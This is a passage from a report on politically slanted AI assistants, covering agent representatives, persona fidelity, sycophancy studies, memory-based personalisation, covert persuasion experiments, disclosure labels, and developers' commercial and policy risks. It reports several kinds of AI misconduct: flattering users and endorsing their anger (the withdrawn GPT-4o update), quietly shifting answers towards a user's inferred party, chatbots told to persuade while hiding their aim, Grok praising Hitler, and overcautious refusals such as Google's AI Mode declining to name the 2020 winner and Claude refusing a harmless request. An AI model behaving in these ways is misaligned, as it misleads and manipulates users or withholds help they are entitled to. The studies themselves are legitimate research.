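People liked taking part themselves best and the single AI least. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between those two, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. When they rated all three side by side at the end, they gave taking part an average of 7.6 out of 10, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, so by that measure the agent closed only a little over half the gap.

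Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This is direct evidence that people recognize the imitated views as their own, which the survey studies lack. However, these accuracy ratings explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. One participant "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People can evidently want to take part themselves even when they accept that an agent represents them accurately.

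The people an agent represents may also change their minds during a discussion, but the agent can only keep arguing for the views they held when interviewed. Participants who joined the discussion changed their own preferred budgets by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points when an agent took their place.

The result may not apply to party politics. The budgets covered subjects such as AI and privacy, on which many people have no settled view for an AI to misrepresent, and all the other speakers were AI agents.

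Accurate agents can also differ in how much they achieve. In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people and scored how close each final budget came to what each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

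Agents got more of what their clients wanted when the clients told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents also did better when they spoke later, but arguing more analytically made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

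If a restaurant owners' association and a group of dishwashers each had an agent that described their views perfectly, the association could still win because it had written better instructions or paid for a better model. This advantage may not last, since everyone has a reason to copy it. In the experiment with real people, participants whose agents happened to be less cooperative were keener on being represented. If everyone chose an agent like that, discussions might become long and unpleasant without anybody gaining influence.

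### What evidence would settle it

To show that a trade unionist persona gives each answer about as often as trade unionists do, a company would need a large, recent survey of trade unionists. Shor and colleagues warn that a model may have memorised the results of an older one. A national poll of 1,000 people might include only a few dozen trade unionists, which would make their percentages too uncertain to judge a model by.

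Wu and Bodhwani add that the match should hold when the prompt is reworded, and that researchers should say how they obtained the model's answers. Asking a model what percentage of trade unionists support a policy is a different test from having it answer as a trade unionist a hundred times. The second test is closer to what users of a persona get.

Research on pluralism often lacks a human comparison of this kind. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both what the model should do and a real population to judge it by. Those populations were whole publics, countries, or social and demographic groups, because that is how surveys sort people. Many viewpoints users might want, such as Catholic social teaching or distrust of both parties, are not standard survey categories.

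There is even less evidence on whether a model gives the reasons that holders of a view would give, or whether they would recognize its version as their own. Multiple-choice surveys record what people think but not why, so someone would have to collect explanations in people's own words and have other holders of the view compare them with the model's. The best available test of recognition is probably Caplan's hour of questioning, with members of the group as judges. A company could run this test for each persona before release, and would have to repeat it whenever it changed the underlying model.

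## What users want and how slanted assistants affect them

Even if a company wrote a trade unionist persona that real trade unionists accepted as representing their views, hardly anyone might choose it. Or many people might choose it and become surer of their opinions and worse informed. Recent surveys and experiments give some idea of how likely each outcome is, although hardly any of them let people choose an assistant's politics.

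### What people say they prefer

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 AI models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans compared the answers for political slant, making about 180,000 judgements. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

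Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Republican and Democratic readers each rated the quality of answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party's readers did. But both groups, and independents, gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant.

That result could be partly circular, because readers also supplied the slant ratings, and someone who likes an answer is less inclined to call it slanted. A second test avoids most of this problem, because the researchers told some models to be neutral. Readers found those answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. One neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a note that the states remain divided. The instruction also made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models.

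None of these answers deliberately took the reader's side, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) included some that did in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 issues and collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of different models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for a policy, one against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side. 7,434 Americans gave their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

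The balanced answers in this study did well with both sides, whose approval differed by less than 5% on average. People slightly preferred answers that argued their own side, but balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval by comparison.

The two studies may differ on first place because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall grouped readers by party, while Stray and colleagues grouped them by their position on the issue. A Republican who opposes the death penalty won't enjoy a conservative defence of it, and such readers would lower Republicans' ratings of Republican-slanted answers. Someone choosing from a viewpoint menu faces a similar problem, since no label will match all her opinions.

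Approval was also lower when the question itself was politically charged. This is a risk for companies, because a user who is angry about wages will probably ask in an angry tone.

### Why people may still use an assistant that agrees with them

People who sincerely prefer balanced answers in a survey could still go back to an assistant that takes their side. Survey respondents rate answers to questions that somebody else chose, and they have nothing at stake. A restaurant owner who has just argued with her staff about pay may mostly want to hear that she was right.

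Such agreement is one form of sycophancy, a term that researchers also use for accepting users' false claims (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Rathje and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that in political conversations, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and regarded the agreeable ones as unbiased. That preference is consistent with the survey results, because a person can prefer agreement to a challenge and still prefer a balanced answer to either. But the findings suggest that people may call an assistant neutral because it shares their slant.

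A similar pattern appears in personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic AI responses with less flattering ones in two experiments with 1,604 people. One experiment used written scenarios in which most outsiders thought the participant was in the wrong, and the other had people discuss a real conflict of their own. Those who received the sycophantic responses thought they were more in the right. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), they were also less willing to repair the relationship and trusted the AI more.

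Users may like an answer in the moment but judge it differently on reflection, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The updated model had praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. OpenAI later explained that the training had made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Those ratings can favour agreeable answers, and they had weakened other parts of the training that kept sycophancy in check. People in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and people complained once they saw how the model behaved across many conversations.

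Users object to sycophancy when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9% of user discussions, particularly about ChatGPT validating harmful thoughts. But sycophancy is difficult to notice when every statement is true. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind number sequences, which was that the numbers were even. The rule was found by 5.9% of those who got help from an unmodified GPT model, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted it. The unmodified model was about as unhelpful as one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses.

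The same thing could happen with a political question. Suppose a shop owner who suspects that wage rises close shops asks for examples. The assistant lists several shops that closed, and she learns nothing about the ones that stayed open.

A company sees every day which answers people like and whether they come back, but it learns what they would prefer on reflection only if it pays for surveys. This gives it a commercial reason to let its assistant drift towards agreeing with users, even if most of them would choose a neutral one.

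### Answers that depend on who is asking

Users can get a slanted assistant without choosing one. An assistant can infer a user's politics from an earlier conversation in which she mentioned her union or her church, and quietly adjust its answers to match. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) warned in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* that such inferences could create an echo chamber.

The best measurement in real accounts comes from the Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, which covered 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

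That shift is small. It equals a tenth of the typical spread in the scores, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer with memory on would be friendlier to the user's party than about 54% of answers with memory off. Nobody could detect this by reading one answer. The gap between answers to a Democrat and answers to a Republican would be about twice as large, assuming memory has the same effect on both.

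Some individual changes were much larger than the average. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer on the Senate race with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3, the most Democratic rating possible. For an Ohio Republican worried about drug costs, turning memory on moved the score from −1.5 to 0, making the answer more neutral.

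Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, because sources and tone barely changed, so a user who checked the citations would miss it. The project calls these results preliminary, and one round of questions can't show whether the slant grows as ChatGPT learns more about someone.

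Even an assistant with no memory can pick up a user's politics from the wording of a question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and checked whether the model's answers took the same side each time. They call the tendency to follow such signals "ideological mimicry".

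| Models | Multiple choice: pairs where the side changed | Free text: pairs where the side changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The free-text column is closest to ordinary use, and there the closed models changed sides in roughly one pair in 80. The figure for open models is less certain, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the text. The closed models also differed from one another on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

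The user's stated ideology affected the models' answers more, and more consistently, than race, gender, age or education. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. These biographies were much blunter than anything ChatGPT is likely to have stored about most of the Princeton participants, which may be one reason the audit found so little. Someone who tells an assistant her politics while asking for help with a speech could get a much stronger slant.

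### How much a slanted assistant changes opinions

In an early experiment on hidden slant, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), about 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with one of three models before making decisions about them. They didn't know whether their model was slanted. The slanted models changed the minds of some people in both parties, though people who knew or cared more than average about how language models work seemed less likely to be swayed. Jillian Fisher presented the research at a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025.

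Other researchers openly instruct a model to persuade, then measure opinions before and after. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a model for nine minutes on average. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer and compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

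These experiments don't measure how often such conversations would happen. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four ordinary weeks, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. A separate group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

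The table compares the effects. The first two rows use percentage points, and the others use standard deviations of people's opinions.

| Experiment | What people encountered | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | One conversation with AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | One conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
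| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 | Not reported |
| Velez and colleagues | Slanted answers when paid to discuss social media | 0.17 | 0.10 after three weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income | 0.034 | Not reported |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. In an imaginary referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1 point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

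The assistant had few opportunities to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments were also weak when people did see them, because they were passing remarks made during tasks such as planning a budget. Among people who received one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, where the assistant could make a sustained argument.

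An assistant's default stance resembles the hidden arguments more than the open conversation, which is moderately reassuring. The comparison is inexact, because a general slant would have more chances to influence users than a slant on a single policy. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and only 0.51% concerned elections or voting. A survey cited in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about this year's elections, and 40% of those had asked whom to vote for. That is only about 3% of adults, but it is several million people, so even a tiny effect on them could matter in a close race.

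A company that wanted more influence could slant its assistant more strongly, or train the model to persuade instead of relying on instructions, but it would risk losing customers. Participants with the slanted assistant saw it as somewhat more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although their use didn't fall detectably during the experiment. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert than usual.

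### Whether a label reduces the effect

Whether a label reduces a chatbot's influence depends on what the label discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, whose label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

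The plain label failed because at least 98% of participants knew they had been talking to a chatbot even without a label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels also failed to make written messages about policy less persuasive.

A general warning can reduce how much persuasive chatbots change people's opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't detectably lower trust in AI in general.

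If that result holds, a viewpoint menu may need more than the names of ideologies. A user who sees the label "Trade unionist" knows which way an answer leans, but she may forget that it leaves things out. A line such as "This answer argues one side" might protect her better, and a company could easily test it.

Warnings about bias also make people resist good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT could correct economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants fully reversed their view. When the researchers first suggested that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party, only 22.1% did. The warning reduced the average change in belief by 28%. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more,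 so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a warning that ChatGPT favoured the participant's own party. Most people who chose a persona they agreed with would see that kind of warning, and it might make them less wary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer a little evidence against this worry, since they found no sign that disclosure worked less well on people who already supported the policy. But their chatbot represented an outside campaign, and a user may be less suspicious of an assistant she picked because it reflects her values.

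### The echo-chamber argument

Rozado fears that assistants with different politics could polarise a country. For that to happen, many people would have to choose an assistant that agrees with them, discuss politics with it fairly often, and become more extreme as a result. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

Demand for slanted assistants looks weaker than assumed. People rate balanced answers almost as highly as answers on their own side, or higher, so a good neutral assistant should keep most of its users. But a company can't predict from ratings of single answers what people would do after months with an assistant that flatters them, and the GPT-4o episode gives reason for caution.

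Political conversations also make up a small share of what people do with assistants. But this average could mislead, because the people who discuss politics most probably have the strongest views. Velez and colleagues expect such people's views to be hard to change, but an echo chamber could still affect them by making them more certain.

The large persuasion effects are weak evidence about the last step because most of those chatbots argued against what people already thought, whereas an echo chamber agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues' more relevant work suggests that agreement makes people more extreme in their political views and more confident in them, at least straight after a conversation. Nobody has shown that this effect builds up over months.

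A like-minded assistant doesn't have to agree with the user about everything. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) assigned chatbots to the user's own party or the opposing one, and had them agree or disagree with the user. It found that defying partisan expectations reduced polarisation. A trade unionist persona that sometimes said the restaurant owners had a point might therefore help reduce polarisation, and would also imitate many trade unionists more accurately.

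On this evidence, the echo-chamber argument is a good reason to design personas carefully but a weak reason not to offer them. The argument is stronger against sycophancy and personalisation that users aren't told about, which also affect people who would have chosen a neutral answer. Several participants at the Hoover Institution meeting thought a marketplace of labelled models was worth the risk of echo chambers, because the alternative was a few companies imposing their own views. Hall was less sure, and asked whether it is good or bad that an assistant chosen for its values "only tells you things you already believe".

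Research still lacks an experiment that compares a slant people choose with the same slant when it is hidden. Researchers could ask several thousand users which assistant they wanted from a labelled set that included a neutral one. They would then randomly split the people who picked, say, the socialist assistant into three groups. One group would get it with its label, another would get the same slanted answers from an apparently ordinary assistant, and the third would get a neutral assistant. Researchers would need to ask for everyone's choice first, because people who want a socialist assistant probably differ from people who don't.

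The groups would use their assistants for several months, as people did in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and would have to consent beforehand to using an assistant that might be slanted. The researchers should measure participants' opinions, how certain they are of them, how well they can state the other side's case, and whether they keep using the assistant. If the labelled group became as extreme as the hidden one, labels would be a poor defence against echo chambers. If only the hidden group changed, a menu would be much safer than an assistant that guesses.

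## What a developer risks by offering political versions

An AI company could find out whether people want a socialist assistant by selling one. Hall made his five personas with prompts, and Rozado trained RightWingGPT for less than $300, so any developer could build a basic version. A good version is harder to build, because nobody has shown that such personas answer as real socialists would. But developers often release imperfect features and improve them later, so commercial and reputational concerns look like bigger obstacles than technical limits.

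The explanation that developers don't offer political versions because they fear lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity comes mostly from outsiders, who infer it from what the companies do. The companies haven't said this themselves. In public, OpenAI and Anthropic say that people should be able to trust an assistant and reach their own conclusions, and OpenAI has warned about assistants that amplify what users already believe.

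In January 2025 OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American AI industry. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), a spokesperson said that OpenAI was streamlining the document and still valued objectivity. The deletion fits that explanation, but it also fits the newspaper's interpretation that political bias had become a touchier subject.

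### One brand for customers of every party

The simplest commercial argument against offering political versions is that they would alienate some users, though this is an outsider's inference. ChatGPT has users in every party. If it offered a MAGA persona, some Democrats would object even if they never used it, and some Republicans would object to a socialist one.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that an AI company can easily cause political offence. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, from the conservative Daily Signal, complained that groups advising Anthropic on elections had taken money from left-leaning donors. DeSmog's *Anthropic Crowdsourced Ethics Feedback at a Far-Right London Confab* (2026) criticised the company from the other direction, because an employee had asked a conference of right-wing politicians to help keep AI companies honest. Kahn's *Anthropic has bucked the rules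 of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* (2026) argues that the company has also suffered for not courting the president. None of these disputes was about a political persona, and a developer that put its name on a libertarian chatbot, for example, could expect worse.

Newspaper publishing offers a counterexample. The British company Reach owns both the left-leaning *Daily Mirror* and the right-leaning *Daily Express*, and few readers of either seem to mind. The two papers have different names, but an AI company could also give its political versions different names.

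A choice of viewpoints might even protect the brand. Hall told Harrison that separate political models seemed like a good idea partly because "no company is seen as dictating values to everyone". At present, a conservative who finds ChatGPT too left-wing can only complain or leave, but with a choice of versions she could try another one. Nobody has tested whether offering these versions would prevent more complaints than it would cause.

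### Blame for what a persona says

Jason Thatcher, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Novak that chatbots won't say whom to vote for because the companies behind them "don't want litigation". He compared them to McDonald's, which dropped its Super Size menu after people began to blame fast food for America's poor health. Thatcher is inferring the companies' motive, and he was talking about endorsements, but personas raise a similar worry. If OpenAI's staff wrote a trade unionist persona that defamed an employer, OpenAI could hardly deny involvement.

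When SpaceX, which now owns Grok, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to tell investors about its risks. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, it named two optional modes, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, which are designed to be less restrained than the standard product. Gizmodo reports that the listed risks included misinformation and exploitative images. SpaceX considered itself exposed even though people choose these modes deliberately. The modes concern sex and rudeness rather than politics, so the filing supports only the general point that a user's choice doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility.

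However, OpenAI already accepts a good deal of responsibility for one-sided text, since its rules let users and outside developers ask for it. OpenAI seems comfortable with this as long as somebody else supplies the viewpoint. If so, Hall's proposal that political groups write the personas would deal with part of the problem.

Outsiders also worry that someone could open a MAGA persona, ask it about immigration, crop out the label and post the answer as ChatGPT's opinion. This is plausible, but people can already do it by telling ChatGPT to adopt that persona and leaving the instruction out of the screenshot. A company could make the viewpoint harder to crop out by having the persona name it in the first sentence of each answer.

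### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of people of colour as Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. Conservatives saw the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating images of people for about six months. On February 26 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value, or roughly $90 billion.

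That figure probably overstates the cost. Investors had other doubts about Google's progress in AI at the time, and by late April Alphabet was worth more than before the scandal. The episode is also a poor guide to what would happen with a labelled menu. Gemini's users had asked for ordinary historical pictures and got an adjustment they hadn't chosen, so the episode is better evidence of the danger of hidden tuning.

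Grok's case was more extreme. On July 8, 2025, while instructed to be "politically incorrect", it praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code change. A Turkish court ordered a block on some Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan.

The effect on contracts was mixed. WIRED reported that the US government's purchasing agency dropped a planned deal with xAI after the posts. But on July 14, six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for three rivals. The purchasing agency made its own deal with xAI that September. A year later the government launched America.gov, a public chatbot that uses both Grok and Gemini, according to *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election* (Bode, 2026). xAI was privately held in July 2025, so it had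 no share price to fall, and it is hard to say how many customers it lost.

Grok's larger documented costs came from sexual images. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that SpaceX set aside over $500 million for possible losses in court. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery. Musk's company did survive an extremely bad political scandal, but it had a very rich owner with friends in government, and a smaller company might not have recovered.

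### When caution causes the scandal

A developer that tries to stay out of politics can also get into trouble. Late on October 27, 2026, a week before the midterms, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of Google's AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, declining to say who won the 2020 presidential election. Others got the same result the next day. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024, but for 2020 it told people to consult the Federal Election Commission. One writer who tried it said his two queries were "identical except for a single digit".

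Google said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. It said the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races had fallen into a "technical gap" between the two. By Wednesday evening, AI Mode was again naming Joe Biden as the winner in 2020.

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the checking system broke and AI Mode fell back on sending people elsewhere. This fits Google's account but leaves some details unexplained. Journalists who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada got a direct answer, and one in Britain got Biden's name until she made her connection appear American. Novak mentions that some people got the same non-answer about 2012, which Google had not listed. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say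 Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that the separate Gemini app named Biden throughout.

Many people assumed that Google was trying to please Trump. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the failure affected the one recent presidential election that he still denies losing, and Google had given his inauguration $1 million and renamed the Gulf of Mexico on its maps for American users. There is no evidence that politics caused the gap, but nobody outside Google can rule it out.

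Google's caution had looked uneven before. The Independent searched for whether Trump was in cognitive decline and got no AI summary, but the same search about Biden produced one. A Google spokesperson replied that its AI features won't respond to every query. States United's *AI and Elections* found that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions than for others.

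Referring people to official sources makes sense for polling places and deadlines, and Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, says Google's products would highlight official sources for that information. But referring someone who asks who won an election six years ago suggests that a settled fact is still in doubt. A single neutral assistant therefore also carries reputational risk, and the risk is worst when the assistant is cautious mostly about one side.

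### Business customers, testing and money

Developers such as Anthropic may care less about voters than about their business customers. PitchBook (2026) estimates that enterprise customers provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them have contracts worth over $1 million a year. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also describes companies as Anthropic's biggest customers. Neither source says that these customers object to political versions, but that is a reasonable inference, since an insurer that uses Claude to answer policyholders wants predictable replies and no arguments about immigration.

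The spillover that Graham and colleagues found partly supports this worry, since a persona trained into the company's main model could change the answers the insurer gets. But a persona that exists only as a prompt in the consumer app wouldn't affect the insurer's version. OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic, also chose a neutral default, so business customers can't be the whole explanation.

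Testing several political versions would cost more than testing one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the tests the company runs on a single default version. It checks Claude for even-handedness before each launch. It also tests Claude with 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and with simulated conversations in which someone tries to get its help manipulating public opinion. Another set of more than 600 prompts tests whether Claude searches the web when asked about the midterms.

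With five personas, the 600 election prompts would become 3,000, which an automatic grader could easily handle. The even-handedness test is a bigger problem, because a trade unionist persona that argued equally well for both sides would have failed. The company would need a separate fidelity test for each persona. Hall told Harrison that large surveys of users were too expensive to run regularly even for ordinary models.

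The claim that this cost deters any developer is again an inference. OpenAI already offers several styles and tones, and xAI has released modes that must have needed careful testing, so companies evidently pay for multiple versions when they expect people to like them.

Holistic News' *Do Chatbots Threaten Democracy?* argues that conservative alternatives have remained limited because a few large companies hold most of the data, computing power and expertise, and because an openly right-leaning chatbot would immediately face accusations of extremism. These explanations also come from an outsider. Gab's Arya, with its garbled answers, and Truth Search, which rents its technology from Perplexity, both look like products of a tight budget. But anyone can now download a capable open model and fine-tune it cheaply, so a lack of resources better explains why partisan assistants are poor than why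 there are so few. Grok's developer has plenty of money, yet even Grok has been conservative on some tests and left-leaning on others.

### What the usage policies forbid

Developers also limit how other people may use their models in politics. They publish these limits in usage policies, which every customer has to accept.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* covers material for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use OpenAI's models to draft a speech that a person will give, brainstorm slogans, summarise polls or write internal memos. It may not use them to mass-produce messages, automate outreach, decide which voters get which message, or run a public chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

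This rule limits the viewpoint menus that developers can build on OpenAI's models. A union federation could probably build an assistant that argues for higher wages in general. An assistant that urged people to vote for a minimum wage measure on the ballot would break the rule, and so would an official Republican or Democratic chatbot. OpenAI could exempt personas in its own app, but it would then be doing what it forbids its customers to do.

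OpenAI has enforced the ban. It cut off the start-up Delphi for making Dean.Bot, which imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. An independent committee supporting Phillips had commissioned the bot and reportedly planned to try again with an open model. A ban like this protects OpenAI's reputation, but determined campaigners can still use other models.

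Anthropic once barred people from using its products to "promote or advocate for a specific candidate, party, issue, or position". Read literally, that would have covered most opinion columns. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped the blanket ban after users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025 the company has instead prohibited uses that are deceptive, that disrupt democratic processes or that target voters. Its 600-prompt test now counts creating campaign content as a legitimate request. The companies' caution is therefore partly a choice, and at least one of them has relaxed it without obvious harm to its business.

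### The complaint against Claude

A developer can also damage its reputation by turning people away. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, accuses Anthropic of denying AI to dissenters. Kendal is associated with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science. Kendal complains that Claude refused to help brand a website, though it invited clarification, and argues that AI companies can tilt markets and politics if they can withhold tools from lawful groups with unpopular views.

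The general worry is reasonable, but the incident is weak evidence for it. Claude refused one request, and Anthropic did not close anybody's account. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and slightly different wording might have worked. To show discrimination, someone would have to send the same branding request many times for both Heartland and a comparable environmental group, and compare how often Claude refused. Still, a user who needs a website may not care whether a policy or poor training caused the refusal.

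Anthropic describes its conduct in general terms. A spokesperson told The Daily Signal, for its story about election advisers, that Anthropic trains Claude "to treat different political viewpoints equally" and tests extensively for bias before every launch. In an earlier Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei rejected the claim that its models were uniquely biased, but said that no company's model "is fully politically balanced in every reply". An unfair refusal could therefore occur without any policy behind it.

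Holy Sexuality, a Christian nonprofit, sued OpenAI, alleging religious discrimination, after the company turned down its application for a nonprofit discount (The Daily Wire's *Christian Group Accuses OpenAI Of 'Brazen' Religious Discrimination* covered the suit). OpenAI settled, and The Federalist's *OpenAI Discount Program Will No Longer Discriminate Against Christian Organizations* (2025) reports that it changed the programme. This dispute was clearer and easier to settle than a complaint about a model's judgment, because the group was challenging a decision about who qualified, which the company could reverse.

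### What a partisan assistant could earn

Developers also have some incentives to offer political versions. People tend to like being agreed with, so a persona that shares a user's politics might keep her talking longer. Longer conversations matter more to a company that sells advertising, as OpenAI began to do on a trial basis in February 2026, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's Political Ad Ban*. But advertisers often avoid political controversy, and OpenAI refuses political ads, so extra hours with a MAGA persona might not be worth much.

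There may also be customers whom no company serves well. In the study Harrison describes, readers from both parties saw a stronger left-wing slant in OpenAI's models than in any other company's. Thatcher expects libertarians and Republicans to go to Grok. But the Republicans in the study became more interested in models that were told to be neutral, so a company can win over some of these people by making its default assistant more neutral, which is cheaper and safer than building a conservative one.

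If a partisan assistant made a profit, it would show that enough people will pay for one, but it would provide little evidence of whether its answers were accurate or good for them. Grok's finances are a poor test of this demand because Grok comes bundled with X, its owner can afford losses, and many people may use it for reasons unrelated to politics. A small profit at Gab would show only that a niche exists. The first company to succeed with a persona made of prompts might soon lose its profits to imitators.

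Failure would also be hard to interpret. A company whose conservative assistant gave garbled answers could go bankrupt even if millions of people wanted a good one.

A large company with users in every party could run the most informative test. OpenAI, for example, could show a random 1% of its American users labelled political viewpoints below its neutral answers for six months. It would then compare their cancellations, complaints and time spent with those of other users, and ask business customers whether they had noticed. If little changed, the commercial case against offering these viewpoints would look much weaker than outsiders assume. However, the trial would not measure the effects of the political row when the press found out about it.

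## What governments allow, demand and discourage

Some of that controversy would probably come from Washington, where the slant of AI models was already a political issue. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

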